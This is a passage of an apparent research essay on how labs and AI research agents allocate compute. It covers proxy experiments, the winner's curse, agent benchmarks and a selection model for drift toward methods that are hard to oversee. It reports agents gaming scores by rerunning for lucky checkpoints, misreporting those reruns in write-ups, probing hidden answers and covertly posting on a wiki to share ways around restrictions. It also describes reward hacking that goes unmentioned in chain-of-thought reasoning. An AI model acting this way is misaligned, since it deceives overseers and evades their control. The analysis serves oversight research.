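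Zela and colleagues found a warning sign in how sharply the loss on held-back data curved as the blend changed. Across 24 designs, this curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with the final error. Stopping the search when the curvature rose too fast cut the average error on one benchmark from 4.66 to 3.05 percent. But they knew to look for such a signal only because they had trained the chosen designs from scratch and seen how badly those designs performed.

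In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much elaborate search methods contributed. They chose designs at random and dropped weak ones early, using a variant of successive halving. On a small language-modelling task, their best design reached a perplexity of 56.4. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 56.3, and DARTS, another search method, reached 55.9 when Li and Talwalkar ran it. Random search had looked much worse in earlier papers, which tried only one or eight random designs. Dropping weak designs early let Li and Talwalkar try more than 300 with two days of computing on one chip. In this case, the early cuts achieved much of what people had credited to clever ways of proposing designs.

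Short tests can rank designs unreliably. In one experiment, four designs from DARTS were each trained for 100 passes through an image dataset, then for 600. The design that led after 100 passes finished last, and the eventual winner had been third. Some of that change in ranking may have been chance, because there were only four designs and their final error rates were all between 2.77 and 3.05 percent.

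### From small models to large ones

Language-model developers save compute in tests by using smaller models as well as shorter runs. A lab rarely learns how often this leads it to the wrong choice, because it trains only the winner at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) also trained the losers at the largest size they studied. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with repeat runs to measure chance variation. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was still better at 1 billion parameters.

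Ranking datasets with 150-million-parameter models gave the same order as at 1 billion parameters in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Eight methods of extrapolating a trend from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings are most likely to change when two scores are close or the test is noisy. If so, many of the mistakes do little harm, because the lab still ends up with a dataset almost as good as the best. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than sevenfold, and a lab that makes a longer jump should expect more errors.

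Even the settings of a small run can determine which dataset wins. Teams usually train every candidate with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a popular dataset with a version that had less near-duplicate text. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer near-duplicates did better at a slightly higher one. Each dataset has its own best settings, so a fixed setting in the small trial favours whichever dataset it happens to suit, even though the team that trains the final model will tune the settings.

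Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate far below normal. The models learn little, but their ranking of datasets depends mainly on whether the data pushes the model in the right direction. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. A small test can therefore be very accurate when someone has worked out what causes its errors.

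Rankings of optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, can also reverse. For *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned a range of optimisers at four model sizes. The best new ones trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. Muon did best in shorter training, but two other optimisers, Soap and Kron, did better when the models were trained on eight times the standard amount of text. Rankings even reversed within a single run, as the learning rate fell towards the end. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that AdamW starts behind Soap but overtakes it in longer training.

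A model's size and the amount of text per parameter thus affect the ranking separately. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that a short run can mislead even if the small model has the same design as the large one, and recommends testing across a grid of sizes and text amounts. Such a grid uses some of the compute that the small trials were supposed to save.

How the lab shrinks the model also matters. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) describes experiments on four recommendation models, which choose the products or posts to show users. When only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users and items, were shrunk, the small models predicted the full-size results poorly. Their rank correlations with those results ranged from -0.05, which is no better than chance, to 0.52. A lab can detect this problem in advance by testing the shrinking method on candidates whose full-size results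 it already has.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small trials mislead mostly because researchers tune them too little. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. When they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, they couldn't find a reliable trend from small models to larger ones, but with 256 they could predict larger models' results accurately.

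Lourie and colleagues tested their method on an old question, where to place the normalization layers that keep a language model's internal numbers in a steady range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle it. They reached the accepted answer, called pre-norm, using about as much compute as a handful of 1-billion-parameter training runs. But when they extended the trends far beyond the sizes they had tested, the result depended on how they fitted the curves. With one reasonable fit, the other design eventually won, and with another, pre-norm stayed ahead. They advise trusting the curves only near the sizes tested.

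Tuning affects which methods get compute next. An established method comes with settings that people have refined for years, while a new one may get four trials. If it takes hundreds of trials on small models to show what a method can do, short tests will favour familiar methods and those that still work with poor settings.

### The winner's curse

Luck affects every early score, because each run starts from random parameters and sees its data in a random order. Suppose a lab runs 20 equally good experiments, and luck shifts each score by a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be 1.87 points too high. Although each measurement is fair, choosing the highest score means choosing the luckiest run. This is the *winner's curse*, and it gets worse when trials use less compute, because the lab can run more of them. With 100 experiments the average overestimate is 2.5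 points, and with 500 it is 3.0.

Real training is noisy enough to distort comparisons between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, accuracy on most tests could vary across repeats of the same 1-billion-parameter run with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among 20 equally good datasets would look 3.7 points better than it is.

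Candidates usually differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 candidates will score about 2.6 points above the average, and about 1.3 of those points will remain in a new run. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision if the lab has nothing else to go on, but it is a mistake to treat its score as an accurate measure of its quality.

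The curse also favours methods with erratic results. Suppose two equally good methods get ten trials each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point for the steady method and 2 points for the erratic one. On average, the best trial will overstate the steady method's quality by about 1.5 points and the erratic method's by about 3.1. An allocator that goes by the best score will usually put its compute into the erratic method.

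Li and Talwalkar found that most papers on architecture search reported only the best design, apparently from a single search. Their own work shows that the result of a single search can be unreliable. One version of their random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than any earlier architecture search on that task. When they repeated the entire search with new random seeds, they got 56.5, which was worse than DARTS.

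Running the winner again from a new random start gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. Successive halving partly corrects for luck automatically, since survivors train for longer and an early lucky streak tends to fade. But it doesn't recover good candidates that were eliminated because they were unlucky in the first round.

### Fast learners and opaque ones

Judging by how ordinary abilities behave, some oversight problems probably appear only in large models or late in training. For instance, a small model can't carry out long reasoning after a brief run, so nobody can check whether people could follow such reasoning. In the experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, small models gave almost no indication of which dataset would do best on a test of yes-or-no questions. Useful signs appeared only partway through the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier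 work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

An early filter can't screen out a problem that nobody can measure yet, but that alone doesn't make the problem more common among the survivors. Suppose that 9 of the 27 candidates in the first example would be hard to inspect at full size, and that this is unrelated to their early scores. On average, 3 of the 9 survivors of the first round will be hard to inspect, then 1 of the 3 survivors of the second, and the winner will be hard to inspect one time in three, the same proportion as at the start. The proportion would rise only if hard-to-inspect methods also tended to score well early. The filter still makes the problem harder to fix, because by the time it shows, the lab has used its 108 units and has no other fully trained candidate.

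The AutoML studies don't show any such tendency. The searches they examined favored candidates that learn quickly. Skip connections and shallow cells are, if anything, easier to follow, since information passes through fewer steps, and a learning rate that falls too soon has no obvious effect on how readable a model is. The studies do show that a short test can steadily push a search in a direction nobody chose.

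Favoring methods that do well early could help or hurt oversight. A training method that keeps a model's reasoning readable might lower performance at first and make up for it later, in which case short tests could easily eliminate it. But the same tests would hold back an architecture that reasons in internal memory if nobody has yet learned to tune it. Models that reason in written English have had years of tuning, so for now small trials may well favor them. That advantage depends on tuning being laborious, and AI agents that can run hundreds of small trials would gradually remove it.

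## What AI research agents do with a compute budget

A bandit rule or an architecture search picks from options that somebody listed in advance. An AI research agent can also think of an experiment that nobody listed, read up on it, change course halfway and decide when to stop. How it spends a compute budget therefore depends on its judgment as well as its instructions. In 2026 several groups tried to measure that judgment, some by comparing agents with people and others by examining records of long runs.

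### Agents against human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made the most direct comparison with people. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Their benchmark supplies the problem, so it covers only design and interpretation. Its eight tasks include selecting text for training, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. They have not published the tasks, to keep the answers out of future training data.

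The model under test describes experiments in words and never writes or runs code for them. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on one H100, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, and reports the results. This split keeps programming skill from being mistaken for skill at choosing experiments. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first, and the model's own reasoning doesn't count towards the chip hours. The model receives a validation score for each solution it submits, but a hidden test set determines the final result.

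Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding agent and budgets, but without AI help designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

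The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert finishes with a score of 80 after 40 hours and the model first reached 80 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model instead finishes with 70 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 70 after 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.30, meaning it needed less than half of the expert's compute to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including salary. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary between tasks, so its lead over the experts could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. The comparison somewhat understates the models' performance because it sets the average of six runs against the best human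 attempt.

The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have thus recently improved much more in how soon they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

TasteVal suits agents in some ways, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, every task fits on one chip, and people have already decided that the problem is worth solving. The equivalent in a company is choosing experiments within a project that has a fast and reliable test. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that agents may be improving more slowly at picking problems.

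An AI labeller with web access sorted the models' 540 final submissions by how much they drew on published work, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, contained none either. Runs with higher multipliers mostly combined published components in new ways. The human experts also mostly combined published components, doing so in 72 percent of their submissions, while 20 percent followed an existing recipe and 8 percent changed a published component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

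People were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new random seed, which makes an allocator vulnerable to the winner's curse. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway, except to fix a bug.

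Extra thinking seemed to make Claude Opus 5.0 more disciplined. In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep working between experiments instead of waiting. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by 38 percent, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 14 percent loss to a 118 percent gain, so the change may have had no effect on efficiency.

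Good predictions save compute, because an agent can skip an experiment whose result it can predict accurately. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Recent models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the minimum error that chance variation allows. If agents get much better at this, they will drop more research directions based on a forecast, without running the experiment, and colleagues will have only the forecast to check.

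### When the task calls for a new method

TasteVal rewards a good score however the model gets it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent has to discover a method it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access. Their task was to improve post-training, the stage that follows a language model's basic training in predicting text. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

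Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, the part of its method that followed the rules achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying earlier techniques that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no gain.

Both agents reran nearly identical training and reported the luckier results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

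Newer models did not fully solve the task either, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, which people had already shown to work, but gave up and moved its compute elsewhere because several early experiments had negative results.

InnovationEval covers only one task so far, and SDPO is a demanding standard because people publish the ideas that worked. Nobody gave a human team the same goal and 3,000 GPU-hours for comparison, and an ordinary research project might have fallen short too.

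The results of the two benchmarks are consistent. Current agents combine known components efficiently when their work is scored quickly, but they are much weaker when success depends on something they haven't seen. An agent with authority over a compute budget would probably divide it well among familiar methods, but it might well give up on an unfamiliar one before anyone had made it work.

Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on real work instead of a benchmark, using sessions from January to March 2026 on open questions such as why a training run kept crashing. The November 2025 model had a win rate of 51 percent, and the April 2026 model had one of 64 percent. With only 129 detours to judge, chance alone could move these rates by 8 or 9 points, so the November model was no better than a coin toss, while the April model was ahead by more than chance would explain.

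Anthropic's test has two limitations: it used moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and it relied on Claude as the judge. Claude had seen how the session ended, so it could recognise a suggestion that resembled the eventual solution, but it couldn't know where the suggestion would have led because nobody tried it. TasteVal avoids the second problem by running the experiments its models propose. Anthropic's test mainly shows that newer models are better at noticing when a researcher has gone wrong.

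### Keep the change or undo it

Beyond benchmark scores, records of longer runs show how agents work. Many of these runs follow Karpathy's AutoResearch, which an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes in detail. The agent can edit only one file. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes and produces one number, which measures how well the model predicts text held back from training. If the number doesn't improve, the agent restores the previous version of the file and tries something else. Karpathy's own run completed about 700 experiments in 48 hours, and the agent kept the changes from 20 of them. Together, those changes made the code 11 percent faster, even though Karpathy had already optimised it.

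In the article's overnight repeat of the exercise on one rented chip, the agent ran 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. The loss fell by 5.9 percent. The biggest gain came from halving the amount of text in each training step, which fits more steps into five minutes. That change helps in a five-minute run, but it may not help at all in a training run of normal length.

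Progress then stopped because a linter, a tool that automatically corrects code, was changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent compared saved versions of the file but never checked the version that ran. For about four hours, it kept proposing ideas and logging plausible numbers, all from experiments that differed from the ones it had chosen. The author found the cause only by reading the logs after the improvements stopped.

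*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that worked under a similar keep-or-undo rule for ten weeks. The agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours on roughly a hundred ideas for an image-recognition network with an unusual design. People wrote the brief and stepped in at a few points, for instance to change the dataset, but the agent chose every experiment.

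The agent's first successful change produced four-fifths of the total gain on the first dataset. The agent kept four of its first six ideas, five of the next seven, and only six of the following 29. Those last six added an average of 0.17 percentage points each. Nearly all of this effort went into adjusting settings, and the agent never concluded that it had exhausted them. People then gave it access to research papers, allowed it to change code more freely and asked for new mechanisms. The share of its experiments that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 percent. Because people made all three changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

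The agent also carried settings over to a larger model and a harder dataset, where several of them did harm. It went back to check them only after people told it to.

Towards the end, the agent repeatedly acknowledged in its notes that it was stuck. It once wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation of the same component. Five such variations failed in a row. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, although its instructions allowed it to try another bold one. On its own initiative, it never took up some of the directions listed in the brief, including repeat runs to measure chance variation.

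Google DeepMind has said that people can read its agents' plans before the agents act. A plan in plain English is useful to an overseer only if it predicts what the agent does next. In this study, an overseer who read that the agent meant to change direction would have expected the compute to go elsewhere, and would often have been wrong.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule that it must undo any change that doesn't beat the current best version. Under this rule, the agent can only improve in small steps. It can't develop two designs at once or combine two ideas that failed separately. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute its retreat after failures to the model itself, not the rule. This explanation is their interpretation. They studied one agent on one problem, tested no other rule, and had no human researcher doing the same work for comparison.

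### Many agents, few ideas

A company can run hundreds of agents at once, so each agent's narrow search would matter less if the agents tried different ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a chance to see whether they do. Claude agents in this Anthropic project closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and read each other's findings on a shared forum.

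In one version of the experiment, people started each agent on a different, loosely worded research direction. In the other, they assigned no directions. A Claude model sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and Wen and colleagues used entropy to track how evenly the agents were spread across them. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six agents are in one family and the other three are each in a different one, the entropy is 1.4 bits.

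When the agents had no assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few types of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. Assigning directions kept their methods varied, and they improved faster and reached a higher final score. Asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many of those ideas also involved self-training. In early trials, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they organised their own work. People helped most by choosing different starting points and leaving the rest to the agents.

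The agents also found similar ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues let them submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, so they tested two of the agents' ideas on datasets the agents had not used in their search. The best idea worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also adapted a third method to Claude Sonnet 4.0 on Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

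Separate runs can resemble each other too. When researchers ran one automated alignment project a second time, the new agents again noticed that the official score had reached its ceiling, built harder tests of their own and pursued roughly the same strategies. In another project, an AI judge scored a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve with new evidence. In both runs, the second of which used a different Claude model, the agents decided that the judge was noisy and repeatedly resubmitted almost unchanged text, hoping for a lucky score.

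Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found more variety when they ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem, with no contact between the runs. They had a language model judge which of two programs took an approach more like that of a third, and turned many such judgments into a map. The eight runs settled in five separate regions of the map, which they call "idea basins". Each run mostly stayed in its region, and an agent that had settled on a poor approach kept refining it. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained even after much more computing.

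One likely reason for the difference is that Wen's agents could read about each other's successes and Cai's could not. The studies also used different tasks and counted ideas differently, so the comparison is rough. Both suggest that how agents allocate compute can depend on chance events early in a run. An agent that happens to start with a weak approach may spend days on it, and a group that shares its results may follow whichever member succeeds first.

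Part of the problem is the agent's conversation history. Cai and colleagues tried clearing it from time to time while keeping the files. On 11 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting four fresh agents from the same files at intervals and continuing with the best of them raised it to 0.71, for the same total compute. The agents seem to have been able to find better approaches, but to have kept returning to old ones because of their earlier reasoning.

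### Do agents prefer what is easy to measure?

This evidence suggests that agents may favour whatever they can measure easily, but most of it can't show whether they do. The people who set up the runs had given the agents a quick score and asked for a better one, so agents that pursued it were following instructions.

In a more informative variation on TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks and told two models only that a hidden score existed. Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.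 The human experts never tried this version, so their results might have dropped just as much.

The models therefore look for a metric even when nobody gives them one. Careful human researchers do this too, and it doesn't mean the models would choose a research direction because its results are easy to measure.

Repeat runs don't fit the suspicion well. The variation between identical runs is very easy to measure, yet Fable 5.1 rarely measured it in TasteVal and the agent in the ten-week study never chose to. In those cases, repeats could only have cast doubt on an improvement. Agents reran experiments freely in InnovationEval and the weak-to-strong project, where a lucky repeat could raise the reported score. The pattern fits agents that pursue the score and measure other things only when that helps raise it. It is suggestive at most, because it comes from different models in different set-ups.

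A better test would offer an agent two research directions that are equally likely to succeed and record how it divides its compute budget between them. One would produce results in minutes, while the other's results would take days or need an expert to read them. None of these studies offered such a choice.

Even an agent with no preference of its own may end up running mostly short trials. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports that agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video over 27 days, using 16 H100s. Each experiment used about one chip-hour on average. A question that takes a hundred chip-hours to answer would have displaced about a hundred of those trials.

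Automated materials labs can produce measurements faster than people can judge them. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction of the research. The lab works about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its team reported making dozens of new materials in days. The team's paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The robots had sped up making and scanning samples, but people still had to decide what counted as a discovery, which took much longer.

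### Science at large

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI and the choice of research topics. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find about 311,000 papers whose authors had used AI. They then placed each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how far each of several batches of papers extended from its centre.

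Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than batches that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work also cited each other 22 percent less often, so scientists were drawing on the same results without engaging much with each other's work. The availability of data seemed to matter most in where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained little.

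The difference in coverage is small, and the distance measure depends on the single most remote paper in each batch. But AI-assisted work was also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread over topics. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may have had more use for AI.

The drift towards data-rich topics in this study is also mainly evidence about human allocators, not AI agents. Most of the papers date from before such agents existed, when scientists used AI to analyse data and chose the topics themselves. They had good reason to choose topics that suited AI, because scientists who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

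### How people choose

People also have biases in how they allocate research effort. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker described one she called the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Her best-known example is neural networks. Their main ingredients existed for decades before graphics chips, designed for video games, made the networks practical to train at scale. In the meantime, most researchers worked on other methods that ran well on ordinary processors.

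The lottery also applies to agents, because they run their experiments on the same chips and software as human researchers, and their training data consists largely of research done with those tools. Safdar and Saadeldin noticed that their agent kept returning to a small set of familiar, widely cited papers when it searched the literature. Human researchers who follow fashion do much the same, and the two people who set the human score in the weak-to-strong project spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers.

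The studies also don't show that people spread their compute more widely than agents do. TasteVal's experts combined known components about as much as the better models did, and nobody has had a human team do the same architecture research for ten weeks. People have a clearer advantage in checking whether a result was due to luck. The strongest experts did this in their first experiment, while Fable 5.1 rarely did it at all.

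Differences between people also give a company some protection against neglecting a research direction, which copies of one model don't automatically provide. Researchers have different training and favourite ideas, and some will keep pressing for a direction that the rest have given up on. If a company replaces 50 of them with 50 copies of one agent, a method that the model tends to overlook could lose all its advocates at once. Assigning the agents different directions could restore this protection, and it need not slow their progress. In the weak-to-strong project, the agents that people had sent in different directions made the fastest progress.

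## When selection by score favours methods that are hard to oversee

If copies of one agent replace many researchers, a shared preference for methods that people can't inspect would harm oversight, unlike a shared preference for large learning rates. Selecting experiments by score will favour such methods only if, among the experiments a lab considers, methods that are harder to inspect tend to perform better.

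### Five research directions that would weaken oversight

Before answering, most current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of text in which they work through the problem, and each token becomes part of the model's next input. In *latent reasoning*, the model skips this text and uses the hidden state, a long list of numbers produced by each pass through the model, directly as its next input. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use the example of working out how many days someone who writes 20 pages a day needs to finish three 400-page books. A model that reasons in text first writes that 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60. A latent model prints only "The answer is 60", so an overseer cannot see the working.

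Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative without removing it. Many models learn from rewards, which make whatever led to a high score more likely next time. If the scoring penalises bad intentions in the chain of thought, the model can improve its score by giving up the intention or by no longer mentioning it. Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend, rose by 26 percent in the model's solutions, while hacking-related words fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An overseer who relied on the text would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run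 without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A third possibility is a model that keeps learning after release. Developers now test a finished model and then release it. If its parameters changed with use, last month's test results might not apply to today's model. After an incident, investigators could study the version responsible only if the company had saved it.

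Groups of agents could also communicate in ways that people don't see. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 messages there, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. Researchers could read the messages once they found them. If a lab trained agents to exchange hidden states instead of text, finding the channel would not be enough to understand the messages, and overseers would lose the record of which agent told another to do what.

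Finally, models can write training data for other models or grade their work. There is far more of this material than people can read, so they know less about what the second model learned and why. The first model's errors can also pass to the second. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) deliberately made three models harder to monitor as test cases, one of them by training it on synthetic documents.

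Each direction also has ordinary attractions, such as lower running costs or less work for people.

### How selection moves the average

Suppose a lab could rate how easy each candidate method is to oversee, for example by the share of a model's mistakes that a reviewer catches in an hour. The lab ignores the ratings and keeps candidates by test score. On average, the survivors' ratings differ from those of the whole pool by

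Δ = i × ρ × σ

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread. The correlation between score and rating, ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if high-scoring methods tend to be harder to oversee. The selection intensity, i, is how far the survivors' average score lies above the pool's, in standard deviations of the scores.

The formula follows from the meaning of correlation if score and rating have a roughly linear relationship. A candidate that scores one standard deviation above average then has an expected rating that differs from the average by ρ × σ. The survivors score i standard deviations above average, so their expected rating differs by i × ρ × σ. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how breeding for one trait will change another.

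If scores follow a bell curve and the lab keeps the top 20 percent of candidates, i is about 1.40. With a correlation of −0.3, the average rating falls by 0.42σ in one round. If reviewers catch an average of 60 percent of mistakes across all candidates, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they will catch about 56 percent among the survivors. With a correlation of +0.3, they will catch about 64 percent. With a correlation of zero, the average stays at 60 percent however few candidates the lab keeps.

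| Share of candidates kept | Selection intensity, i | Shift when ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | −0.24σ |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | −0.42σ |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | −0.62σ |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −0.80σ |

When the average changes modestly, the share of extreme cases can change more. If the ratings also follow a bell curve and the lab keeps the top fifth of candidates by score, the tenth that are hardest to oversee will make up about 19 percent of those it keeps.

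When agents set up trials quickly, a lab has more candidates to choose from and can select more stringently. Choosing the best of 500 candidates instead of the best of 20 raises i from 1.87 to 3.04 and the shift from 0.56σ to 0.91σ.

Chance variation in the scores slows the drift towards methods that are hard to oversee. If the correlation between a method's true quality and its ease of oversight is −0.3, but half the variance in scores is due to chance, the correlation between score and ease of oversight is only −0.21. Keeping the top fifth of methods then lowers the average ease-of-oversight rating by 0.30σ instead of 0.42σ. Repeat runs and better tests reduce the chance variation, which is normally an improvement. But if the true correlation is negative, they also speed up the drift, because the lab gets better at identifying the methods with the highest true quality.

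### When the selected model becomes the allocator

Repeated selection keeps shifting the average only if each round's candidates start from the previous round's survivors. They usually do in research, where most new trials modify the last winner. Suppose each generation starts exactly where the previous one ended, new variations are as diverse as before, and ρ stays at −0.3. After five rounds of keeping the top fifth, the average has fallen by 2.1σ, and reviewers catch 39 percent of mistakes, down from 60 percent.

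The drift is much smaller if each round inherits only part of the accumulated shift. If people redesign each winning method enough to remove half of that shift before the next round, the fall levels off at 0.84σ and reviewers still catch about 52 percent.

The fall could accelerate if the selected model also becomes the allocator, because the model can then change the terms of the formula. A more capable allocator may run more trials, which raises i. It may also tune opaque methods until they score well, which would make ρ more negative. If ρ went from −0.3 to −0.5 in equal steps over the five rounds, the total fall would be 2.8σ.

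People may also become less able to correct the drift with each generation of agents. A manager who reads an agent's plans can notice that it keeps putting compute into methods that nobody can inspect. But if those methods produced the agent, its plans may reveal less about why it made its choices, and the manager is less likely to overrule them.

The same loop would help oversight if ρ were positive, since each allocator would be easier to oversee than the last. A company could also interrupt a harmful loop by keeping an older, better-understood model in charge of compute. How much this matters depends on the sign of ρ. There is evidence about the sign from both small research models and commercial models.

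### Latent reasoning in small models

Coconut, a 2024 method, trained a language model to reason in hidden states instead of written steps, replacing a few steps at a time. It did worse than written reasoning on school mathematics but better on some logic puzzles that involve searching through possibilities. *The Latent Space*, a 2026 survey, describes later methods. Some compress a written chain of reasoning into a few compact states, and others keep revising a thought without writing it down. Others follow several candidate lines of reasoning at once, or extend this kind of reasoning from text to images.

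Much of the theoretical appeal of latent reasoning is that a hidden state can hold far more information than a token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats putting a thought into words as lossy compression. A token chosen from 128,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits. A hidden state with 2,048 numbers could carry 2,048 bits, about 120 times as much, even if each number held only one useful bit. These figures describe capacity, which a model still has to learn to use.

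So far, small models don't seem to use latent reasoning well. Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. One answered immediately, one reasoned in writing, and two used the latent methods CODI and SIM-CoT, which both learn from written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each version.

| How the model reasons | School mathematics | Commonsense questions |
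|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5 | 68.3 |
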